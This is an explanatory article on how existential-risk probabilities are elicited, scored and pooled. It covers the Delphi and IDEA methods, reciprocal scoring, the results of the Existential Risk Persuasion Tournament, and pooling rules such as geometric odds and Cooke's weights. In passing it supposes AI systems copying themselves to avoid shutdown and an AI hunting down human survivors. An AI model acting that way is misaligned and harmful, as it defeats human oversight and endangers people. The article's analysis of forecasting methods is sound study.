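Every model of an existential risk needs some probabilities that nobody can calculate from data, such as the chance that a nuclear war would lead to extinction. Assessors have to ask people for those numbers, or for the probability of the whole category. Expert elicitation is a planned way of getting probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Much of the planning goes into avoiding errors that can occur when experts simply discuss the question in a room, such as moving their estimates towards the first number mentioned or deferring to senior colleagues.

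### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. The experts in a Delphi study fill in questionnaires and don't know who gave which answer. A typical study has these steps:

| Step | What happens | Error this should reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Organisers collect open comments and turn them into precise questions | Vague definitions and forgotten scenarios |
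| First estimates | Each expert answers alone | Copying the first or most senior speaker |
| Feedback | Organisers send everyone the median (the middle answer), the spread and the anonymous reasons | Gaps in what each expert knows |
| Second estimates | Experts revise their answers, and those far from the median explain why | Misread questions, and good arguments that only a few people noticed |
| Further rounds | Organisers repeat the last two steps until the answers settle | Mistakes that survived the earlier rounds |

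In a newer procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), each expert first studies the question alone and writes down the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. People who start from a best guess tend to give too narrow a range around it, so this order should reduce overconfidence.

The experts then see everyone's answers without names and discuss them with a facilitator. The discussion is for sharing evidence and checking whether everyone answered the same question, and the experts don't have to agree. Suppose one expert gives nuclear war 5% and another gives it 0.05%. If the first was thinking of a war that kills 10% of humanity and the second of extinction, they may not disagree. Afterwards each expert gives a second estimate in private, so nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. The organisers then average these estimates to cancel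 out some of the random error.

Experts can agree in the last round without having learned anything. If each of them moves halfway towards the median after every round, the spread shrinks to a quarter in two rounds without any new evidence. Neither procedure corrects errors that all the experts share. If everyone fills in a form with five boxes for pandemics and one for nuclear war, the layout biases all the answers in the same direction, and averaging them doesn't remove the bias.

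### Absolute probabilities and shares

An assessor can ask for an absolute probability, such as the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100, or for a share, which is the chance that AI is the cause if a global catastrophe happens. The 25% that Metaculus forecasters gave AI in June 2026 is a share.

Shares of total risk make it easier to compare categories when people disagree about how dangerous the world is overall. Suppose a pessimist gives nuclear war 10% and AI 5%, while an optimist gives them 1% and 0.5%. Their absolute estimates differ by a factor of ten, but they agree that nuclear war is twice as large a risk as AI. Using shares also means people don't have to choose between numbers like 0.01% and 0.001%, which hardly anyone has practice with.

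A risk's share of the total can change even if the risk itself stays the same. Suppose nuclear war has a 4% chance of causing the next catastrophe, AI has 2% and pandemics have 2%. AI's share is 25%. If a treaty cuts the nuclear risk to 1%, AI's share rises to 40%, although its risk is still 2%. People who give shares also have to assign every catastrophe a single cause, and the number of causes listed on the survey form can raise or lower their answers.

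It's probably best to ask forecasters for both the probability of each type of catastrophe and its share of the total risk, so that the answers can be checked against each other. Someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 2% probability, all catastrophes together 8%, and AI a 50% share of the total has made a mistake somewhere, because 2% is only a quarter of 8%.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

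Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually reward accuracy, often measured by the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

No one would be left to reward a correct prediction of extinction, and humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. If one person gives extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.4%, they give survival chances of 97% and 99.6%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

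Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose rewarding forecasters for how closely they predict each other's forecasts. Organisers divide forecasters with strong track records into two independent teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The organisers can score the predictions as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the year 2100.

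It isn't obvious why rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers would lead to honest ones. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, predicting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If they all wrote 0, none would gain by switching. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, their best choice is to do it too.

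This assumes that people who study a question carefully expect each other to reach the same answer. That might be reasonable for pandemic deaths, but careful people reach very different answers about AI.

In a more general version of the model, a forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize, with weight π. Their best answer is then

forecast = (α × own best estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

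If forecasters expect the others to be unbiased, the two estimates are the same, and forecasters do best by answering honestly. But suppose someone believes a risk is 4%, expects the others to say 1%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Their best answer is then (4% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 1.75%, less than half of what they believe.

Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and propose recruiting people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. They also discuss forecasters who ignore evidence they think the other team hasn't seen. This should be rare with large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Their suggestions for preventing laziness and cheating include anonymous teams and prizes for good explanations.

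They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 members of an online panel, who predicted ten outcomes for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win $100 for accuracy, and another could win it for coming closest to the answers of a group of superforecasters. A control group knew that the organisers would pick winners at random. The group predicting the superforecasters was almost as accurate as the group rewarded for accuracy. Their median errors were 0.52 and 0.53 standard deviations, respectively, below the control group's average error, while the control group's median was 0.34 below it. On another measure, which also took account of the ranges people gave, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy, but still better than the control group.

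The superforecasters in this experiment had plenty of data, though, and were competing on accuracy. Superforecasters have no comparable data or feedback on extinction, and a forecaster who copied their mistakes would get an excellent score.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used the method to rank policies against Covid-19, and they designed it to avoid a problem with conditional questions. Someone who thinks masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government mandates masks than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately. Conditional questions about AI have the same problem, since strict regulation may be most likely if AI has already done serious damage.

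*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls scores of this kind a silver standard that should gain credibility only if it proves statistically useful. It recommends that forecasters also predict the other team's median on every long-run question, and that they practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds before estimating existential risks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

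The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that studies forecasting methods, tried out some of these ideas in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote an overview of the results with FRI, swaps the two numbers, but her tables include answers from 88 superforecasters.)

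The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. FRI offered money for persuasive explanations, for predicting other participants' forecasts, and for accuracy on questions with early answers.

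A catastrophe in the XPT means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. These are the superforecasters' medians for 2100, from Hadshar's overview:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
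| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| **Sum of these rows** | 7.98% | 0.47% | |
| **Total, from a separate question** | 9.05% | 1% | |

Superforecasters judged nuclear war nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war, and probably the nuclear winter, whereas an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

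The experts gave higher estimates, with a median total risk of 20% for a catastrophe and 6% for extinction. AI experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. In relative terms, they disagreed about as much on both. A comment on that announcement gives the experts' median for extinction from nuclear war as 0.55%, 7.4 times the superforecasters' figure. For AI, the factor is 7.9. Both groups therefore put extinction from AI at a little over five times extinction from nuclear war. This agreement is more useful for ranking categories than the disagreement about levels.

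Ord and the superforecasters disagree about whether engineered pandemics or nuclear war is the larger risk, although Hadshar thinks they agree on the ratios between risks. Ord's table puts the risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war and the risk from engineered pandemics at 33 times, while the superforecasters put nuclear war at about seven times engineered pathogens.

The XPT's pathogen figures deserve less weight than its others. FRI's funders worried that questions about engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information, so participants answered them only once, in a survey after the tournament, without debating them for months as they did the other questions.

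The size of a risk also differs from its priority. Participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, $50 billion. Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that in the final survey superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI for the $50 billion. The superforecasters may have thought nuclear war was the larger problem but AI had received too little money so far.

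### Why the categories don't add up to the total

The catastrophe rows add up to 7.98%, not far below the separate estimate of 9.05% for the total. But the extinction rows add up to only 0.47%, less than half the stated total. The gap is proportionally larger for 2050. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes by that year at 0.3%, but their medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes add up to 0.04%. Including the whole pathogen risk to 2100 would add only 0.01 percentage points to that sum.

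Overlap between the categories can't explain why the total is larger than the sum, because overlap would make it smaller. The superforecasters may have attributed more than half of the risk to causes that weren't on the list, such as climate change or something nobody has thought of. Those causes would then have a combined risk of 0.53%, which is higher than the superforecasters' estimate for AI.

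The gap could also come from the use of medians, which don't add up the way individual answers do. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a different risk:

| Forecaster | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Second | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Third | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.2% |
| **Median** | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The median total risk can be four times the sum of the category medians even when every forecaster is consistent and leaves nothing for unlisted causes. To find out how much of the gap in real forecasts comes from unlisted causes, you would have to subtract each forecaster's category estimates from their own total, then take the median of the differences.

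Rounding may also contribute, because 1% is a natural figure to give for someone who wants to say that extinction is very unlikely. In the experiments on unpacking, separate estimates of the parts usually added up to more than the whole. In the XPT they added up to less, which is another reason to suspect that medians or rounding explain some of the result.

### Pessimists and optimists

FRI found that estimates were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave AI a higher risk also tended to give higher risks to nuclear war and pandemics. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with FRI's research director, discusses a possible explanation. People may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect governments to respond, and either belief would affect their estimates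 for every category. Or they may use the probability scale differently, so that one person's "very unlikely" is 1% and another's is 0.01%.

Either way, organisers should have the same people estimate every category they want to compare. Suppose a pessimist gives both AI and nuclear war 5%, and an optimist gives both 0.5%. If only the pessimist is asked about AI and only the optimist about nuclear war, the risk from AI will look ten times as large, although both people think the risks are equal. The experts' medians have this weakness, because the AI figure comes from AI experts and the nuclear figure presumably comes from nuclear experts.

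If pessimism affects all categories about equally, it should mostly cancel out when we compare each category's share of the total risk. According to Astral Codex Ten, in the summer of 2022 Metaculus forecasters gave a global catastrophe a 30% chance, while superforecasters gave it 9%. But the two groups were much closer on AI's share of the total, which was about 20% on Metaculus (6% out of 30%) and about 24% among the superforecasters.

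Shares aren't fixed, however. By the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Metaculus figures had risen to 15% for AI and 38% in total, giving AI a 39% share. The drop to 25% in June 2026 may not be a real fall, because that figure comes from a direct question about shares. XPT experts and superforecasters also disagreed about shares at the lower threshold. The AI experts' 12% is 60% of the experts' total for catastrophes, compared with 24% for the superforecasters.

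### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI had hoped that months of discussion would persuade some participants to change their minds. Few did, even among the most active, and even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

The debate may not have been very good. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled in a comment on FRI's announcement that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten nearly everything except their own notes. About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

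The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement treat preventing extinction as a priority, so some of the gap between the groups may come from who signed up.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with a smaller group and a single topic, bringing together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics for eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. FRI reported that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered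 their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

Neither misunderstanding nor different expectations about the next few years explains much of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change both sides' estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer should narrow the median pair's gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

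They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Where AI ranks among the risks to 2100 may therefore depend a lot on when people expect it to become that powerful.

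Timing explains only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the XPT, participants had to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so a sixfold gap remained. The comparison is a bit shaky because the new question didn't specify AI as the cause. Read literally, it covered extinction from any cause, which the superforecasters had already put at 1%.

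Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when they can't soon be proved wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

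Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' forecasts, didn't settle the dispute either. The people with the best scores gave lower estimates of the risk from every source. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters had a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI. The median for the top fifth of AI experts was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people.

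These scores also may not measure good judgement about risk. Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. The two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. And if people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone whose own view is close to the median will score well without special insight. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts of it, which is what you would expect if people make that assumption.

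### Percentages and "1 in X"

The tournament's researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' estimates and the experts'. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, then estimated each risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

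The new answer for extinction is 750,000 times lower than the old one. People are unlikely to have changed their minds that much, so at least one of the two methods doesn't measure what they believe.

The low answer isn't obviously the better one. The median species of early human or close relative lasted about 620,000 years, which implies roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction by 2100. An estimate of 1 in 15 million therefore implies that modern humans are nearly 2,000 times as safe as those species were, despite nuclear weapons. This could be true, since there are now billions of us, but few respondents can have meant to claim that.

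The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The format could matter because, as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) explains, people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who wants to express a tiny risk might therefore be happy with 1% but find 1 in 100 far too alarming. The examples could matter because people may compare the risk with them. The median answer of 1 in 15 million is slightly lower than the chance that a newborn becomes president, as if people had found the rarest example on the list and chosen a somewhat lower probability.

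Four groups would be enough to test whether the format is the main cause of the drop. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the examples. If the percentage estimates were also far lower with the examples, the format wouldn't be the main cause.

Running this on experts would be even more useful. An FRI employee, replying to comments on the XPT announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already thought about their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would turn the experts' 6% into 1 in 12,500.

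The wording of a question affects experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey in which some AI researchers named the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and others gave its probability by a given year. The two forms are logically equivalent, but they led to different answers on every prediction question. The survey didn't involve tiny probabilities. FRI announced a plan to develop better methods for forecasting those in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Its research director told Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024 that nobody yet knew how to obtain such forecasts, and a year later FRI still listed the methods as future work.

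The wording had much less effect on how people compared AI with other risks. The last column of this table divides the median for AI by the median for all causes:

| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Experts | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| College graduates, percentages | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |

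The totals differ by a factor of up to 900,000, but the shares only range from 38% to 50%. This consistency is encouraging for comparing categories, but it could partly reflect how people answer when they are unsure. People who know little about a risk may give it about half of the total, and a bias towards equal shares would also produce answers near half when the options are AI and everything else.

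Readers can also misjudge these numbers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that frequencies may be clearer than percentages for probabilities below 1%, but warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. The superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction are therefore clearer as 380 in 100,000 for AI and 74 in 100,000 for nuclear war than as 1 in 263 and 1 in 1,351.

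### How accurate the forecasters have been so far

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts did almost equally well overall. Both groups beat the educated public by a wide margin, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

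Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

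The four outcomes mostly have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. The evidence is therefore probably closer to that of a single surprise, which would favour the experts by 2 or 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour them by about 65 to 1, but that assumes the outcomes are independent. The outcomes are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill anyone.

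The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only about AI.

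FRI had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts to trust. It compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the risks to 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. But there were only 38 questions, many about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, so the comparison could easily have missed a weak relationship.

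More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has affirmed it, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it would favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

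## Combining many estimates into one

The XPT figures for superforecasters and experts are medians of many answers, which often differ enormously. FRI could have combined the same answers by another rule and published different numbers. The choice of rule can even affect which of two categories looks larger.

### The rules

Pooling means turning several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean, also called the linear pool:

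pooled probability = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The median is simply the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. You convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back to a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, so researchers also call it logarithmic pooling. The result can be very different from the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), forecasts of 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%, while their arithmetic mean is about 25%.

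Extremising pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, towards 0 or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use this formula:

extremised p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, nothing changes. If a is 2.5, 70% becomes 89% and 30% becomes 11%.

Suppose three judges give category A 10%, 1% and 0.01%, and all three give category B 1%:

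| Rule | Category A | Category B | Larger category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.67% | 1% | A |
| Median | 1% | 1% | Tie |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.48% | 1% | B |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with a = 2.5 | 0.00016% | 0.0010% | B |

The arithmetic mean of A depends almost entirely on the judge who said 10%. If the most sceptical judge lowered their answer from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the mean would still be 3.67%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.48% to 0.10%. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other judges said. Some superforecasters in the XPT did give extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero.

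### Why the judges disagree

Each rule is exactly right in some situations, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world*. The arithmetic mean is right if the judges' answers describe alternative cases, only one of which is real. Suppose the three judges of category A each rely on a different theory, one of the theories is true, and you have no idea which. The chance of a catastrophe is then 3.67%, and the two low answers don't make the 10% theory less likely. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts from a similar problem, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and you don't know which of them to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

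The geometric mean of odds gives the right answer if all the judges rely on the same evidence, or if two judges with separate evidence each report twice the log-odds that their evidence supports. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the rule as averaging evidence. If the judges started from the same probability, the pooled answer is what someone who also started there would believe after seeing evidence of average strength.

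Averaging evidence is too cautious when people have honestly found different things. If two judges start from a shared probability π and then find independent evidence, the correct formula is

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

Suppose two judges both start at 1%, and each finds a separate reason to go up to 4%. Someone who knew both reasons should estimate 14.7%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 4%.

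People who estimate existential risks probably disagree for several of these reasons at once. Participants in the XPT shared a lot of evidence, which counts against multiplying their odds. But many seem to have different theories of how AI will develop. At most one of those theories can be right, which is a reason to use the arithmetic mean.

### Results on questions with known answers

Most of the evidence about pooling comes from forecasting tournaments on politics and current events. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. Its rule, which averages log-odds and then extremises the result (moves it further from 50%), was more accurate than several widely used alternatives.

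Baron and colleagues give two reasons why extremising can help. The first is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, someone can be at most one point too high but up to 99 points too low, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards 50%.

The second reason also applies to the median and the geometric mean of odds. People who know that they are missing information stay closer to 50%. If everyone says 60% for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident. But extremising doesn't always improve the estimate. Baron and colleagues also found cases where the best value of a was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

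*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) measured how much of the benefit of pooling comes from cancelling random errors. When untrained forecasters predicted events 30 days ahead, averaging their probabilities reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07. It also increased bias and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02, for a net gain of about 0.05. Averaging on a scale without end points, much like log-odds, avoided most of the pull towards 50% that averaging probabilities causes. Discarding the highest and lowest answers also helped untrained forecasters but made almost no difference for superforecasters.

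Simple rules for combining forecasts often perform similarly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that the median generally did better than the mean when pooling the first thirty forecasts on each tournament question. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports nearly identical Brier scores, 0.1140 for the mean and 0.1138 for the median, for a system that pools ten forecasts from a language model.

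On 899 Metaculus questions with known answers, the Brier score was 0.138 for the arithmetic mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved these scores to 0.122, 0.121 and 0.116, a larger effect than switching between the three rules. Extremising the geometric mean with a = 1.5 improved the scores further, but that value was the best only in hindsight. On a slightly smaller set of questions, a = 2.5 barely changed the Brier score but clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

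### Why this evidence may not carry over to tiny probabilities

The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of p and a forecast says f, the expected penalty for the error is (f − p)². Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and a rule gives 1%. The forecast is ten times too high, but the penalty is only 0.000081, less than half the difference in score between the mean and the median in the *AIA Forecaster* test. A rule could therefore overstate the probability of every rare event tenfold and still win a tournament.

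Researchers also sometimes alter extreme forecasts before testing aggregation rules. Satopää and colleagues changed every forecast of 0 to 1%, because their model couldn't handle zeros. This matters little for a question such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership within four months. But for extinction from AI in the XPT, where the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, it would have moved the most sceptical superforecasters from the bottom of their group to well above the median.

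Extremising could move a small probability in the wrong direction. The usual formula pushes every probability below 50% towards zero, which makes sense if people who lack information stay close to 50%. But someone who knows little about extinction may start from a very low probability and be reluctant to raise it. In the example above, two judges each went from 1% to 4% for separate reasons, and the right answer was 14.7%. Extremising their pooled forecast of 4% with a = 2.5 gives 0.035%, about 400 times too low.

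Pushing the forecast away from the judges' shared starting point would be better. If two judges start at 1% and have independent evidence, doubling the forecast's distance from 1% on the log-odds scale gives exactly 14.7%. But the forecasters in the tournament data didn't routinely report their starting points, so Satopää and colleagues had to assume 50% for the one rule in their comparison that needed a starting point. For existential risks, people may not agree on a starting point.

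Extremising also exaggerates the ratios between categories. With a = 2.5, a 1% risk becomes more than 300 times as large as a 0.1% risk, instead of ten times. The order stays the same, but a reader would get a very different idea of how to divide a budget.

### Cooke's performance weights

The rules so far treat all the experts equally. Roger Cooke's method, also called the Classical Method, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes two scores. Calibration measures how well an expert's stated uncertainty matches the true answers, so about nine in ten of their 90% ranges should contain the truth. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges. It is needed because anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide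 to be useful.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, unless their calibration is below a cutoff:

wᵢ = calibrationᵢ × informativenessᵢ, or 0 if calibration is below the cutoff

pooled probability = (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019) notes that some experts can have no influence. Suppose the judge who gave category A 10% falls below the cutoff, and the judges who said 1% and 0.01% get 60% and 40% of the weight. The pooled estimate for A is then about 0.6%, which makes B larger than A. If the judge who said 0.01% falls below the cutoff instead, and the judges who said 10% and 1% get 60% and 40% of the weight, the pooled estimate is 6.4%.

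Cooke's weights usually beat equal weights when researchers test both on the seed questions used to set Cooke's weights, but this gives Cooke's weights an unfair advantage. If twenty people answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, the chance that at least one of them got eight or more right would be about two in three. That person would look like an expert but would have no better chance than anyone else of doing well on the next ten questions.

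*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on panels of language models. The weights gave the best balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they weren't the best on every measure. They were most useful when the panel included unreliable models, and equal weights were competitive when all the models were strong.

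Learned weights can work well when there is enough data. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divided 70 language-model forecasters into 16 overlapping comparisons and learned the weights from separate training questions. In 11 of the 16, some pair of weaker models was more accurate than the strongest single model. But each comparison had over 1,000 shared questions, far more than panels on existential risk have. Bolger and Rowe, cited in the comparison of Cooke's method with SHELF, argue that ten seed questions aren't enough to tell who is well calibrated. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

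Forecasters can be weighted by their accuracy on seed questions, which have known answers, but no seed question can be about a past human extinction. Organisers would have to ask about things like disease outbreaks or AI benchmarks and hope that the skill carries over. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), accuracy on questions with known answers had almost no correlation with estimates of the risks to 2100, so weighting people by accuracy would probably have changed the pooled risk very little. Selecting people by how well they predicted other forecasters' answers would have lowered it a lot, because the superforecasters who did this best gave much lower estimates.

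### Merging categories before or after pooling

How the categories are divided can affect a pooled estimate even if each judge's own answers are perfectly consistent. Suppose two judges divide the future into a catastrophe of type A, a catastrophe of type B, and neither:

| | A | B | Neither | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 8% | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| Second judge | 2% | 8% | 90% | 10% |
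| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| Geometric pooling | 4.08% | 4.08% | 91.84% | 8.16% |

For geometric pooling with three outcomes, you take the geometric mean of the probabilities in each column, which gives 4%, 4% and 90%. These add up to 98%, so you divide each by 0.98. The pooled total risk is then 8.16%, even though both judges put it at 10%. If you merge A and B before pooling, the pooled total is 10%.

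The arithmetic mean gives 10% either way. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls this the marginalisation property, meaning that you get the same result whether you add up the parts before or after pooling. Any weighted average has this property, as long as each judge's weight stays the same across categories. Under fairly general conditions no other rule has it, a result that Tammet and colleagues trace to McConway (1981) and to Aczél and Wagner (1980).

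The same effect that caused the loss of 1.84 points can reverse a ranking that every judge agrees on. Suppose both judges give pandemics 10%, nuclear war 9% and neither 81%, but they split the pandemic risk differently. One puts 8% on laboratory accidents and 2% on deliberate attacks, and the other does the reverse. If the form has separate boxes for the two kinds of pandemic, geometric pooling gives pandemics a total of 8.16% and nuclear war 9.18%, even though both judges consider pandemics the larger risk.

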